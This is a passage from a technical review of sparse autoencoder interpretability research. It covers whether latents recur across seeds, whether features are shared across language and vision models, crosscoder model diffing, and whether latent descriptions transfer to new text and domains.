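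The two positions conflict less if we separate claims about what a model represents from claims about what a latent can be used for. Someone who says that a model represents a particular feature should show that the latent recurs, since otherwise it may be one of many possible axes. But someone who uses a latent to detect spam can test it on labelled messages, and it doesn't matter whether another seed would have found it unless they retrain the SAE and want to keep the old description. Reporting consistency, as the 2026 paper proposes, is a small burden compared with discarding every latent that fails to recur.

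### Stable but narrow

Stable latents can be general or specific. Those that Gerasimov and colleagues found range from broad concepts to single words, such as "lock" and "firm". Unstable latents often respond to fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how varied the tokens are that each latent fires on. Both the stable and unstable groups included latents that fire on only a few different tokens and latents that fire on many, so variety alone doesn't separate the groups.

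Whether a latent recurs depends on whether training finds the same direction each time, not on how much that direction covers. Every run finds the same solution for a common word with one clear direction. A broad category that occupies several dimensions can be divided in many ways, and each run may divide it differently. This may be why the latent for proper nouns almost never reappears, while the one for percent signs had a match.

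Very small dictionaries tend to have broader latents, but they also leave fewer ways to divide up the activations. Either could explain their high match rates, so the rates alone don't show that broad latents are more stable. Separating the two effects would require comparing broad and narrow latents within the same dictionary.

A latent that recurs across seeds can also fail on the same inputs each time. Absorption lowers the loss regardless of the seed, so if every run learns a latent for "short", the "starts with S" latent could fail to activate on that word in all 96 dictionaries, even though its direction recurs in each one.

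## Which features different models share

Retraining an SAE on the same model with a different seed changes many of its latents, so researchers need to compare any match rate between models with the match rate between SAEs trained on one model.

Universality is the presence of corresponding features in independently trained models. Researchers use the word for three different claims:

- Individual latents correspond, so a latent in one model fires on the same text as a latent in another.
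- Dictionaries have similar geometry, so latents that point in similar directions in one model have counterparts that do the same in the other.
- One dictionary can serve several models.

None of these guarantees the others. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could each have a perfect counterpart in a second model, yet the two directions could be nearly parallel in one model and perpendicular in the other. A dictionary trained on both models might also reconstruct both models' activations well, even if separately trained dictionaries would have divided them differently.

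### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Lan and colleagues tested the first two claims on public SAEs for pairs of related models, such as Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose firing correlated most strongly with its own. They dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the latent pairs remained.

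They compared the geometry of these pairs with two measures that don't depend on how each model's axes are rotated. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of decoder directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between latents within each model and correlates the two lists.

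For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. RSA was only 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. A linear transformation can therefore align the main dimensions of the two dictionaries, but the distances between latents in one dictionary only weakly match those in the other.

The agreement also varies by topic. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of latents for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. In Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, 21 pairs for countries reached only 0.39, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

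Correlated firing does not guarantee similar geometry. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. Dropping unsuitable pairs raised the scores considerably, so the high scores describe a selected minority of latents. Because the method correlates firing token by token, it only works for models with the same tokenizer.

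### Universal SAEs

Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 6,144 latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model $i$ encodes a batch of images into a list of strengths $z^{(i)}$. The decoders of all the models then reconstruct their own activations from that list:

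$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j \lVert x^{(j)} - D^{(j)} z^{(i)} \rVert$$

A latent lowers this loss most if it helps to reconstruct every model, so training favours shared features.

More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. A latent can do this while firing on different images in each model, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it fired in all three at once. Only 27% to 34% of firings did so, depending on the model, but the share was 50% to 80% for roughly the 100 most important latents. They also found that latents that fired in all three models at once more often contributed more to the reconstruction, partly because a latent that fires often tends to score higher on both measures.

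Some latents fired only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. DINOv2 learns partly by matching different crops of the same image, which may make it sensitive to viewpoint.

Thasarathan and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds the same latents by matching the shared dictionary to SAEs trained on each model separately. The share of latents whose match had a cosine similarity above 0.5 was 23% for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two SAEs trained separately on the same model also differ, and without a comparison to that difference, the low overlap is weak evidence of new concepts.

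### SharedSAE

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time.

The four models use different tokenizers, so one may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". An alignment program therefore extends each model's span of tokens until all four spans contain the same text, then takes the activation at the last token of each span. One token per model was enough in 93% of cases.

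Each model's encoder then computes a strength for every latent. If $a_m$ is the list of strengths for model $m$, the latents that stay active are

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing each list by its Euclidean length matters because typical activations in these models differ by a factor of up to about a thousand. Suppose three latents have strengths (3, 4, 0) in one model and (0, 300, 400) in another. Scaled to length one, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the middle latent has the highest total, 1.4. Without scaling, the last latent would have the highest total only because the second model's numbers are larger. When Ognev and colleagues left out the scaling, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total, so the selection depended almost entirely on Gemma's activations.

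All four models use the selected latents, but each has its own strengths and decoder directions. The loss measures how well each model's strengths reconstruct its own activations and, after rescaling, those of the other three models.

Running all four models to select latents would be impractical, so in half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four. After training, any of the models can select latents on its own. The dictionary explained 73% of Gemma's variance when Gemma alone selected the latents, compared with only 16% in an early version trained without these steps.

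In this single-model mode, the final SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Separate SAEs explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of their performance. The median correlation between a latent's strengths in different models was 0.785, compared with 0.428 when Ognev and colleagues matched the latents of separate SAEs. They also trained a Universal SAE on the same models. It explained 76.0% of the variance, but its median correlation was zero because its latents agreed across models only within a frequently used core.

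When each of the four models selected its own 128 latents for the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four. These shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance. Many of the selected latents therefore differ between models, but most of those add little to the reconstruction.

Researchers can add a new model later by training only an encoder and decoder for it. Ognev and colleagues tested this by training on three of the models and adding the fourth afterwards. The new encoder and decoder explained on average 97.9% as much variance as the added model's separate SAE, and the added model's latents correlated with those of the other models as strongly as in joint training. The procedure worked about as well for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture from the original four.

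### Whether the sharing is found or imposed

SharedSAE's training rewards agreement between models, so high correlations alone don't show that the models had the same features beforehand. When Ognev and colleagues removed the part of the loss that reconstructs one model from another's strengths, in an early version, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Most of the agreement remained, but joint selection still favoured it.

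In a more informative test, which used no dictionary, a linear map from one model's raw activations to another's explained 61% of the variance on average. Much of the shared information was therefore in the models before anyone trained an SAE on them. Mapping through the shared latents raised the figure to 73%, even though the dictionary was not yet fully trained.

When Ognev and colleagues matched two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds, the median correlation was 0.77. SharedSAE's latents correlate slightly more strongly than that between different models. The comparison uses only one pair of SAEs, but it fits the earlier evidence that separate runs can divide the same activations in different ways. Joint training makes all the models use the same division. It therefore seems to find most of the shared information already in the models, but to partly impose the way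 that information is divided into latents.

The agreement does not depend much on the training text, since the median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, which the SAE had not seen. It is weaker in the geometry of the decoder directions, which had an SVCCA of 0.34 between models, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

Agreement between models is also weaker in the latents' effects on output. Ognev and colleagues added the same latent's direction to two models and listed the 30 tokens each model then favoured most. The median overlap was 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat underestimates the agreement, because models can express a concept in different words. For example, adding the direction of a latent for geological layers favoured English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Still, a latent can respond to the same property in all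 four models without having the same effect in each.

Only 24 latents, or 0.07% of the dictionary, clearly responded in just one model, and 21 of those responded only in Gemma. A shared dictionary is likely to leave out features specific to one model, because a latent that helps one model usually lowers the loss less than a latent that helps four. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the models have almost no features of their own.

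### Latents that belong to one model

Researchers who want to find differences between models often use a crosscoder. In the usual design for two models, A and B, a crosscoder computes one strength per latent from both models' activations, and gives the latent a separate decoder direction in each. To decide whether latent $i$ is shared, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

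A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes to both models, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to model A.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same text and compared them. One was an ordinary model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models share.

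The low cosines are weak evidence of an error, because the two models have different axes, so even perfect counterparts can have a cosine of zero. To correct the supposed error, Chaudhari and colleagues forced some latents to have the same direction in both models. They then counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. These counts are also hard to interpret, because the models' axes differ.

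A standard crosscoder does have a bias towards shared latents, but for a different reason. A shared latent reduces the error for two models at once, so latents for a single model struggle to compete. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. It reserves a set of latents $I_A$ for model A and a set $I_B$ for model B, and leaves the rest, $I_S$, for both:

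$$\hat{x}_A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i d_i^A \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i d_i^B$$

Training does not reward a reserved latent for being useful to the other model. On artificial data with known features, this design recovered more of the features that only one model had, but also labelled more shared features as exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models, using exclusive partitions of 5%. They examined latents with potentially worrying descriptions and found these among the exclusive ones:

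| Model | Compared with | Exclusive latents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower latents for its positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | American exceptionalism |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | refusal on copyright grounds, and identifying as ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party |

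Steering with these latents had the effects their descriptions suggest. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Steering against the party-alignment latent made it give a more truthful answer, while steering towards the latent produced an answer that read like propaganda. Steering towards the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a sandwich recipe. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce.

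A reserved latent is exclusive to one model by design, so its place in the dictionary doesn't prove anything about the model. To check whether the other model lacked the feature, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated each latent's direction into that model with a separately trained linear map and steered both models. A language model rated how much their behaviour differed, from 1 to 5. Every latent with a reported rating in the table scored 5. A poor translation could also produce a high rating, so the test suggests, but doesn't prove, that the other model has no simple counterpart.

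Most exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening. Some of the findings also depend on the seed. The broad party-alignment latent appeared with all three seeds, while the American exceptionalism latent appeared with two. An exclusive latent also does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may represent the party's positions well without having a direction like Qwen's for aligning its output with them.

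### Translating directions between models

Researchers can also move a single direction from one model to another without a shared dictionary. Model stitching does this by learning a matrix $P$ and an offset $b$ that turn the activations of model A into those of model B:

$$h_B \approx P h_A + b$$

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. When the later layers of GPT-2 medium continued from translated activations of GPT-2 small, the prediction loss was 3.08, worse than GPT-2 medium's own 2.77 but almost the same as GPT-2 small's 3.07. The translation therefore seems to lose little information, and the result is limited by what the smaller model has computed.

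Whole SAEs transfer less well. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B raised the unexplained variance from 21% to 42%. A transferred SAE is still a good starting point for further training. An SAE for Pythia-160M initialized from a translated Pythia-70M SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

Probes transferred better. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself.

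The average result for steering hides large differences between languages. Chen and colleagues computed a direction for each of several European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They used these directions to make Gemma 2 models answer in that language without being told to. For each language, they compared a model's own direction with one translated from the other Gemma model. The translated direction worked almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others, and it tended to work better for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well overall.

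How well a latent transfers between models also depends on its content. Chen and colleagues had a language model change the topic of sentences but keep their structure, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" could become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it fired on all versions of a sentence, as a latent for the last comma in a list would, and semantic if it fired on only some. Structural latents transferred more consistently between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium than semantic ones, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Latents that work in many domains may therefore be safer to transfer than latents for one topic. But the test covers only two closely related models, and it measures correlations, not effects on behaviour.

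Directions can also be translated between model families. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in Llama and found the shared crosscoder latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They averaged the Qwen directions of those latents, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama.

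Using a separate map for each pair becomes cumbersome with many models, since connecting every pair among five models in both directions takes 20 maps. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect every model to a common space. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small networks. The space has no sparse latents, so its individual coordinates need not be meaningful, but researchers can train probes and SAEs on it.

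Kim and colleagues built the space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then added OLMo-2-7B by training only its adapters. Nine probes trained on the first four models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. Transfer was again uneven. The bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo but at least 0.956 on the other four models.

These models had passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues trained a linear map from each candidate to Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it identified the matching text among 4,096. Maps from the accepted models succeeded at least 90% of the time, and maps from the rejected ones at most 5%. The results therefore show how much compatible models can share, but not that most models are compatible.

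### What converges as models improve

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge towards a common statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence supports only a weaker form of this claim.

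The dispute is about two kinds of measure, both of which compare how two models arrange the same inputs. Neighbour overlap finds the $k$ inputs nearest to each input in each model and counts how many they have in common. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for input $i$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input, after subtracting the average of each column. In its linear form,

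$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a change of overall scale.

Suppose each model places six words on a line. The first model puts "cat" and "dog" at 0 and 1, "car" and "bus" at 10 and 11, and "apple" and "pear" at 20 and 21. The second model swaps the positions of the animals and the vehicles. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1, but CKA is only 0.25.

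Gröger and colleagues show that raw CKA can rise with model size even between unrelated models. With $n$ inputs and activations of $d$ dimensions, its chance level grows roughly as $d/n$, so wider models score higher. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. For neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

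Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, and recomputes the score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, a raw score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 would become 0.2. If a study reports the best pair of layers, the correction also picks the best pair after every shuffle.

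Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to short distances found no alignment after the correction. More capable models therefore increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. The remaining correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence that the whole geometry converges, but this evidence is much weaker than it seemed before the correction.

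Neither hypothesis determines whether dictionaries share latents, because both measures compare whole activations. Two models could have the same latents with the same strengths on every input, but with different angles between the latents' directions. CKA would then be below 1, even though one shared dictionary could fit both models perfectly. Conversely, every input could have the same neighbours in both models while their activations decompose into different latents.

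Gröger and colleagues compared language models with vision models and asked whether similarity rises with capability, whereas SharedSAE compares language models of similar size with one another. In SharedSAE, a linear map explained 61% of the variance. This shows considerable overall agreement, which is compatible with a weak trend between text and images.

Choosing each latent's best match among thousands raises the correlation by chance, just as picking the best layers does, so it needs the same correction. This choice inflates the 0.428 for separately trained SAEs but not SharedSAE's 0.785, so the real advantage of the shared dictionary may be larger than 1.8 times.

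Agreement on neighbours is more encouraging for methods that divide activation space into regions, such as the MFA. If two models place the same inputs close together, their regions could contain the same inputs even when their directions share nothing. But Gröger and colleagues used one activation for each whole text or image, while an MFA groups the activations of single tokens, so researchers would have to test separately whether MFA regions match across models.

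## Whether an explanation found in one context holds in another

An explanation can fail when the text changes, even if the model and the dictionary stay the same. Researchers usually describe a latent from the passages where it fires most strongly in one collection of text. The explanation transfers if the latent keeps that meaning on another kind of input, with adequate precision and recall.

Precision can fall sharply even when the latent's behavior doesn't change. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the tokens that have a feature and on 1% of those that don't. Then 99% of its firings are correct in a test set where half of the tokens have the feature, but only 8% are correct where one token in a thousand has it.

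A description of a latent can also score well on one set of tokens and much worse on a wider set. Zhang and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B SAEs for the most selective latent that fires on 70% of tokens starting with B. The latent they found also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". A rule meant to describe it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

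### Rejecting, recognising and covering

Zhang and colleagues test separately whether latents stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs, still fire on familiar concepts, and cover a concept absent from the SAE's training data. They separate these tests because a latent that never fired on new text would never fire wrongly there, but it would be useless.

The researchers used Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and looked for the latents that best identified each class when they fired together. When artificial unfamiliar points made up a fifth of the data, only 2.2% of them activated the latents for any class. But rejecting such points increased the error on the familiar photographs, which rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs as the share of artificial points grew. The artificial points lay in random directions, so they were probably easier to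 reject than real photographs of similar objects.

To test coverage, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs without one class, a fish called the tench. When the training data included tench, a single TopK latent detected it with an F1 of 0.98. When tench was left out, the best combination of latents reached 0.80. For ReLU SAEs, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74 (precision 0.94, recall 0.61). Someone who looked only at the photographs that activated this combination would see almost nothing but tench, and would not notice that it missed about four in ten tench photographs. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate with a linear classifier, so other classes might transfer less well.

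### Reusing descriptions on new medical texts

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, directly tested whether written descriptions of latents hold on new text. They trained an SAE with 3,072 latents on embeddings from CURE, a benchmark for searching biomedical literature. A language model described each latent from its strongest examples, then used only the description to estimate the probability that the latent would fire on other texts. Bouchacourt and Brison applied the same descriptions to five collections the SAE was not trained on, and correlated the estimates with the actual firing.

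| Collection | Kind of text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | biomedical literature | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD | medical articles | 0.33 |
| Bioinformatics | web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| Medical Sciences | web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| NFCorpus | mostly biomedical literature, on nutrition | 0.26 |
| Biology | web pages and Wikipedia | 0.23 |

The descriptions kept between half and three quarters of their correlation. Genre similarity doesn't explain the differences well, since NFCorpus resembles CURE more than the bioinformatics pages do but has a lower score.

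Descriptions also predicted firing better than raw examples did. When the language model received the example passages instead of descriptions, the correlation was 0.31 on CURE and between 0.14 and 0.22 on the new collections. The examples already did worse than the descriptions on CURE, and their correlation fell only slightly more on the new collections. Putting the pattern into words therefore seems to improve predictions on every collection, but to reduce the drop on new ones only slightly.

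Even 0.44 is a modest correlation. Part of the reason may be the small language model, which gave a probability of 0.1 or less in 76% of cases. Five medical experts did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average judgement and the actual firing, but they judged only 30 latents, drawn from the 60 with the highest scores. The test also cannot distinguish a latent that changed its meaning on new text from one whose description was slightly wrong from the start.

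### One concept in several forms

A medical term looks much the same in any collection of text, whereas an abstract property can take very different forms. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied one such property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage that may or may not contain the answer.

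They then applied these latents to four other sets of questions. IDK resembles SQuAD, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. Questions in the third set ask for the result of an equation in which one variable may have no value. Those in the fourth ask for the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name.

On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe on the raw activations about 90%. Neither was reliable across the other kinds of question, though several latents and the probe did well on equations in the later of the two layers tested. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did well on the actor questions, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so the failures seem to come from the kind of question rather than its wording.

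Heindrich and colleagues then searched each set separately and found latents with over 80% accuracy on each one. Chance can't explain this, because if none of the 131,000 latents had anything to do with answerability, the best would reach only about 60% on the 600 questions about actors. Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good latents exist but that the usual selection method can easily miss them.

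This conclusion holds for each set on its own, but the best latent differed between sets, so the result doesn't show that any single latent represents answerability in general. For example, a latent for famous names would do well on the questions about actors but wouldn't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about equations.

Two simple remedies did not improve transfer. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other sets. Selecting latents on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made transfer worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions come from pairing a question with the passage for a similar question, which is only one way for a question to be unanswerable. A better selection set would presumably include several kinds of unanswerable question.

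### Probes on shifted data

Linear probes on raw activations are the natural standard of comparison, and they generally transferred better than latents in the broader tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained logistic regression classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's raw activations and on selected latents for eight tasks, then changed the test inputs. They changed the language in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder versions of two tests of grammar and logic.

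Part of this gap is unrelated to transfer, since adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered performance across 113 datasets without any shift. But an explanation can also fail to transfer. A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The description fitted the English text, but the latent detects an English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

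Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the probes relied on irrelevant latents that happened to match the labels in the training data. For three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents did not transfer.

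An irrelevant latent can seem to be a good classifier within one dataset. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the latent's accuracy would presumably disappear in a dataset without this difference. A logistic regression on raw activations relied on punctuation too, so the problem is not specific to SAEs.

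One advantage of latents is that SAE training never uses the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences and compared it with CoLA, a standard dataset of grammaticality judgements. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of CoLA's labels. On those disputed sentences, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. The probe and the logistic regression, which each used many inputs, had probably learned some of the errors in the labels. A latent may therefore generalise better than a probe when the labels are narrow or faulty.

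### Latents that cross from text to images

Some latents in the 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet fire across contexts that differ much more than English and French do. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on pictures of the bridge. Many latents respond to the same concept in several languages. Some respond to both concrete and abstract forms of an idea, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of security flaws.

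The SAE can't have learned the link between text and pictures, because its training data contained no pictures. The model must represent both in a similar direction, so the latent responds to both. A latent can therefore transfer to a context missing from its training data if the model represents that context similarly to one that was included.

These examples show that such transfer is possible but not how common or complete it is. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activates a latent matches the latent's description. These ratings measure precision but not recall, so the latent for the bridge could miss many pictures of it. They also chose latents with simple meanings and warn that these are not representative. The living-room latent comes from a different model and a much smaller dictionary, and the two studies don't show which of these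 differences matters.

Heindrich and colleagues also cite Bricken, Marcus and others (2024), who found that latents used to detect questions about bioweapons carried over to other languages in some settings. They note that this task, unlike detecting answerability, depends mostly on vocabulary.

### Dictionaries for one domain

If broad dictionaries transfer unevenly, researchers could train a dictionary for the domain they care about. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that an SAE trained on all kinds of text uses its limited number of latents for the most common patterns, leaving few for the details of any one field. They point out that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, while the largest dictionary trained on it had latents for only about 60% of them. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues suggests something similar, since it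 guarantees recovery of common atoms before rare ones.

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with answers. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width at every L0. The researchers also fitted a linear map from the activations to each SAE's errors, where a good fit means that the dictionary missed features that exist as directions. The fit was worse for the medical SAEs, which indicates that they missed less of what a dictionary could have captured.

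The latents also differed in content. Examples from the medical dictionary respond to taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while examples from Gemma Scope on the same kind of text respond to the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The broad dictionary's latents were less informative about medicine but about as easy to explain, since descriptions of both groups had F1 scores above 0.9.

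However, about 94% of the training examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. The dictionary might therefore be as specific to exam questions as to medicine, and its latents could miss features of doctors' notes. The gains on medical text also don't show what such a dictionary loses on other text.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this loss. They took an SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on general educational web text, and continued its training on a billion tokens from one domain. They compared this fine-tuning with a method that leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a small second SAE on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the original reconstruction of an activation $x$, the second SAE learns to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of

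$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

and the combined reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active per token in training. Its decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire.

The table gives the share of variance explained. On general text, the original SAE explained 71.9%.

| Domain | Original, in domain | Boosted, in domain | Boosted, general text | Fine-tuned, in domain | Fine-tuned, general text |
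|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 83.7% | 44.8% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 71.9% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

Fine-tuning gave the best results inside each domain but lost about 20 to 27 percentage points on general text. The fine-tuned SAEs also used more latents on general text, 66 to 95 per token instead of 50, and still explained less. Boosting improved results less within the domain but barely reduced them outside it. Adding all three second SAEs at once lowered results by about one percentage point or less in each domain and on general text.

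Boosting leaves the original latents' activations unchanged, so their descriptions remain as accurate as before. Fine-tuning can change any latent, so a researcher would have to check every description again.

Many of the added latents seem to represent something new. For example, one responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the three original latents closest to it respond to numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk. However, second SAEs trained too briefly, on fewer than 100 million tokens, could lower the explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because their latents interfered where they were not useful.

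Boosting makes a dictionary more complete but does not make its existing latents more general. It also can't repair absorption, because the second SAE learns from the first one's reconstruction error, and absorption may not leave any.

### Telling the causes of failure apart

When an explanation fails in a new context, the dictionary may have no general latent, the researcher may have selected the wrong latent, or the general latent may have gaps. Each cause needs a different remedy, and labelled examples from both contexts can help identify the cause.

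A researcher can first train a linear probe on raw activations from both contexts together. If the probe works in both but no single latent does, the model represents the property and the dictionary lacks a general latent for it. Several narrower latents might still cover it together, perhaps one for "living room" and another for its French equivalent. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent the property as one direction, and a different dictionary may not help.

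If some latent does work in both contexts, the original selection picked the wrong one, and searching the combined examples will find the right one. This search would also answer the question that the separate searches for answerability did not.

When a latent has a gap, it remains precise but misses particular cases. Absorption produces gaps that can change with the text, because they depend on which features occur together. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent these gaps by breaking up the combinations of features. They replaced 30% of the text's tokens with an ellipsis before it entered the language model, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations.

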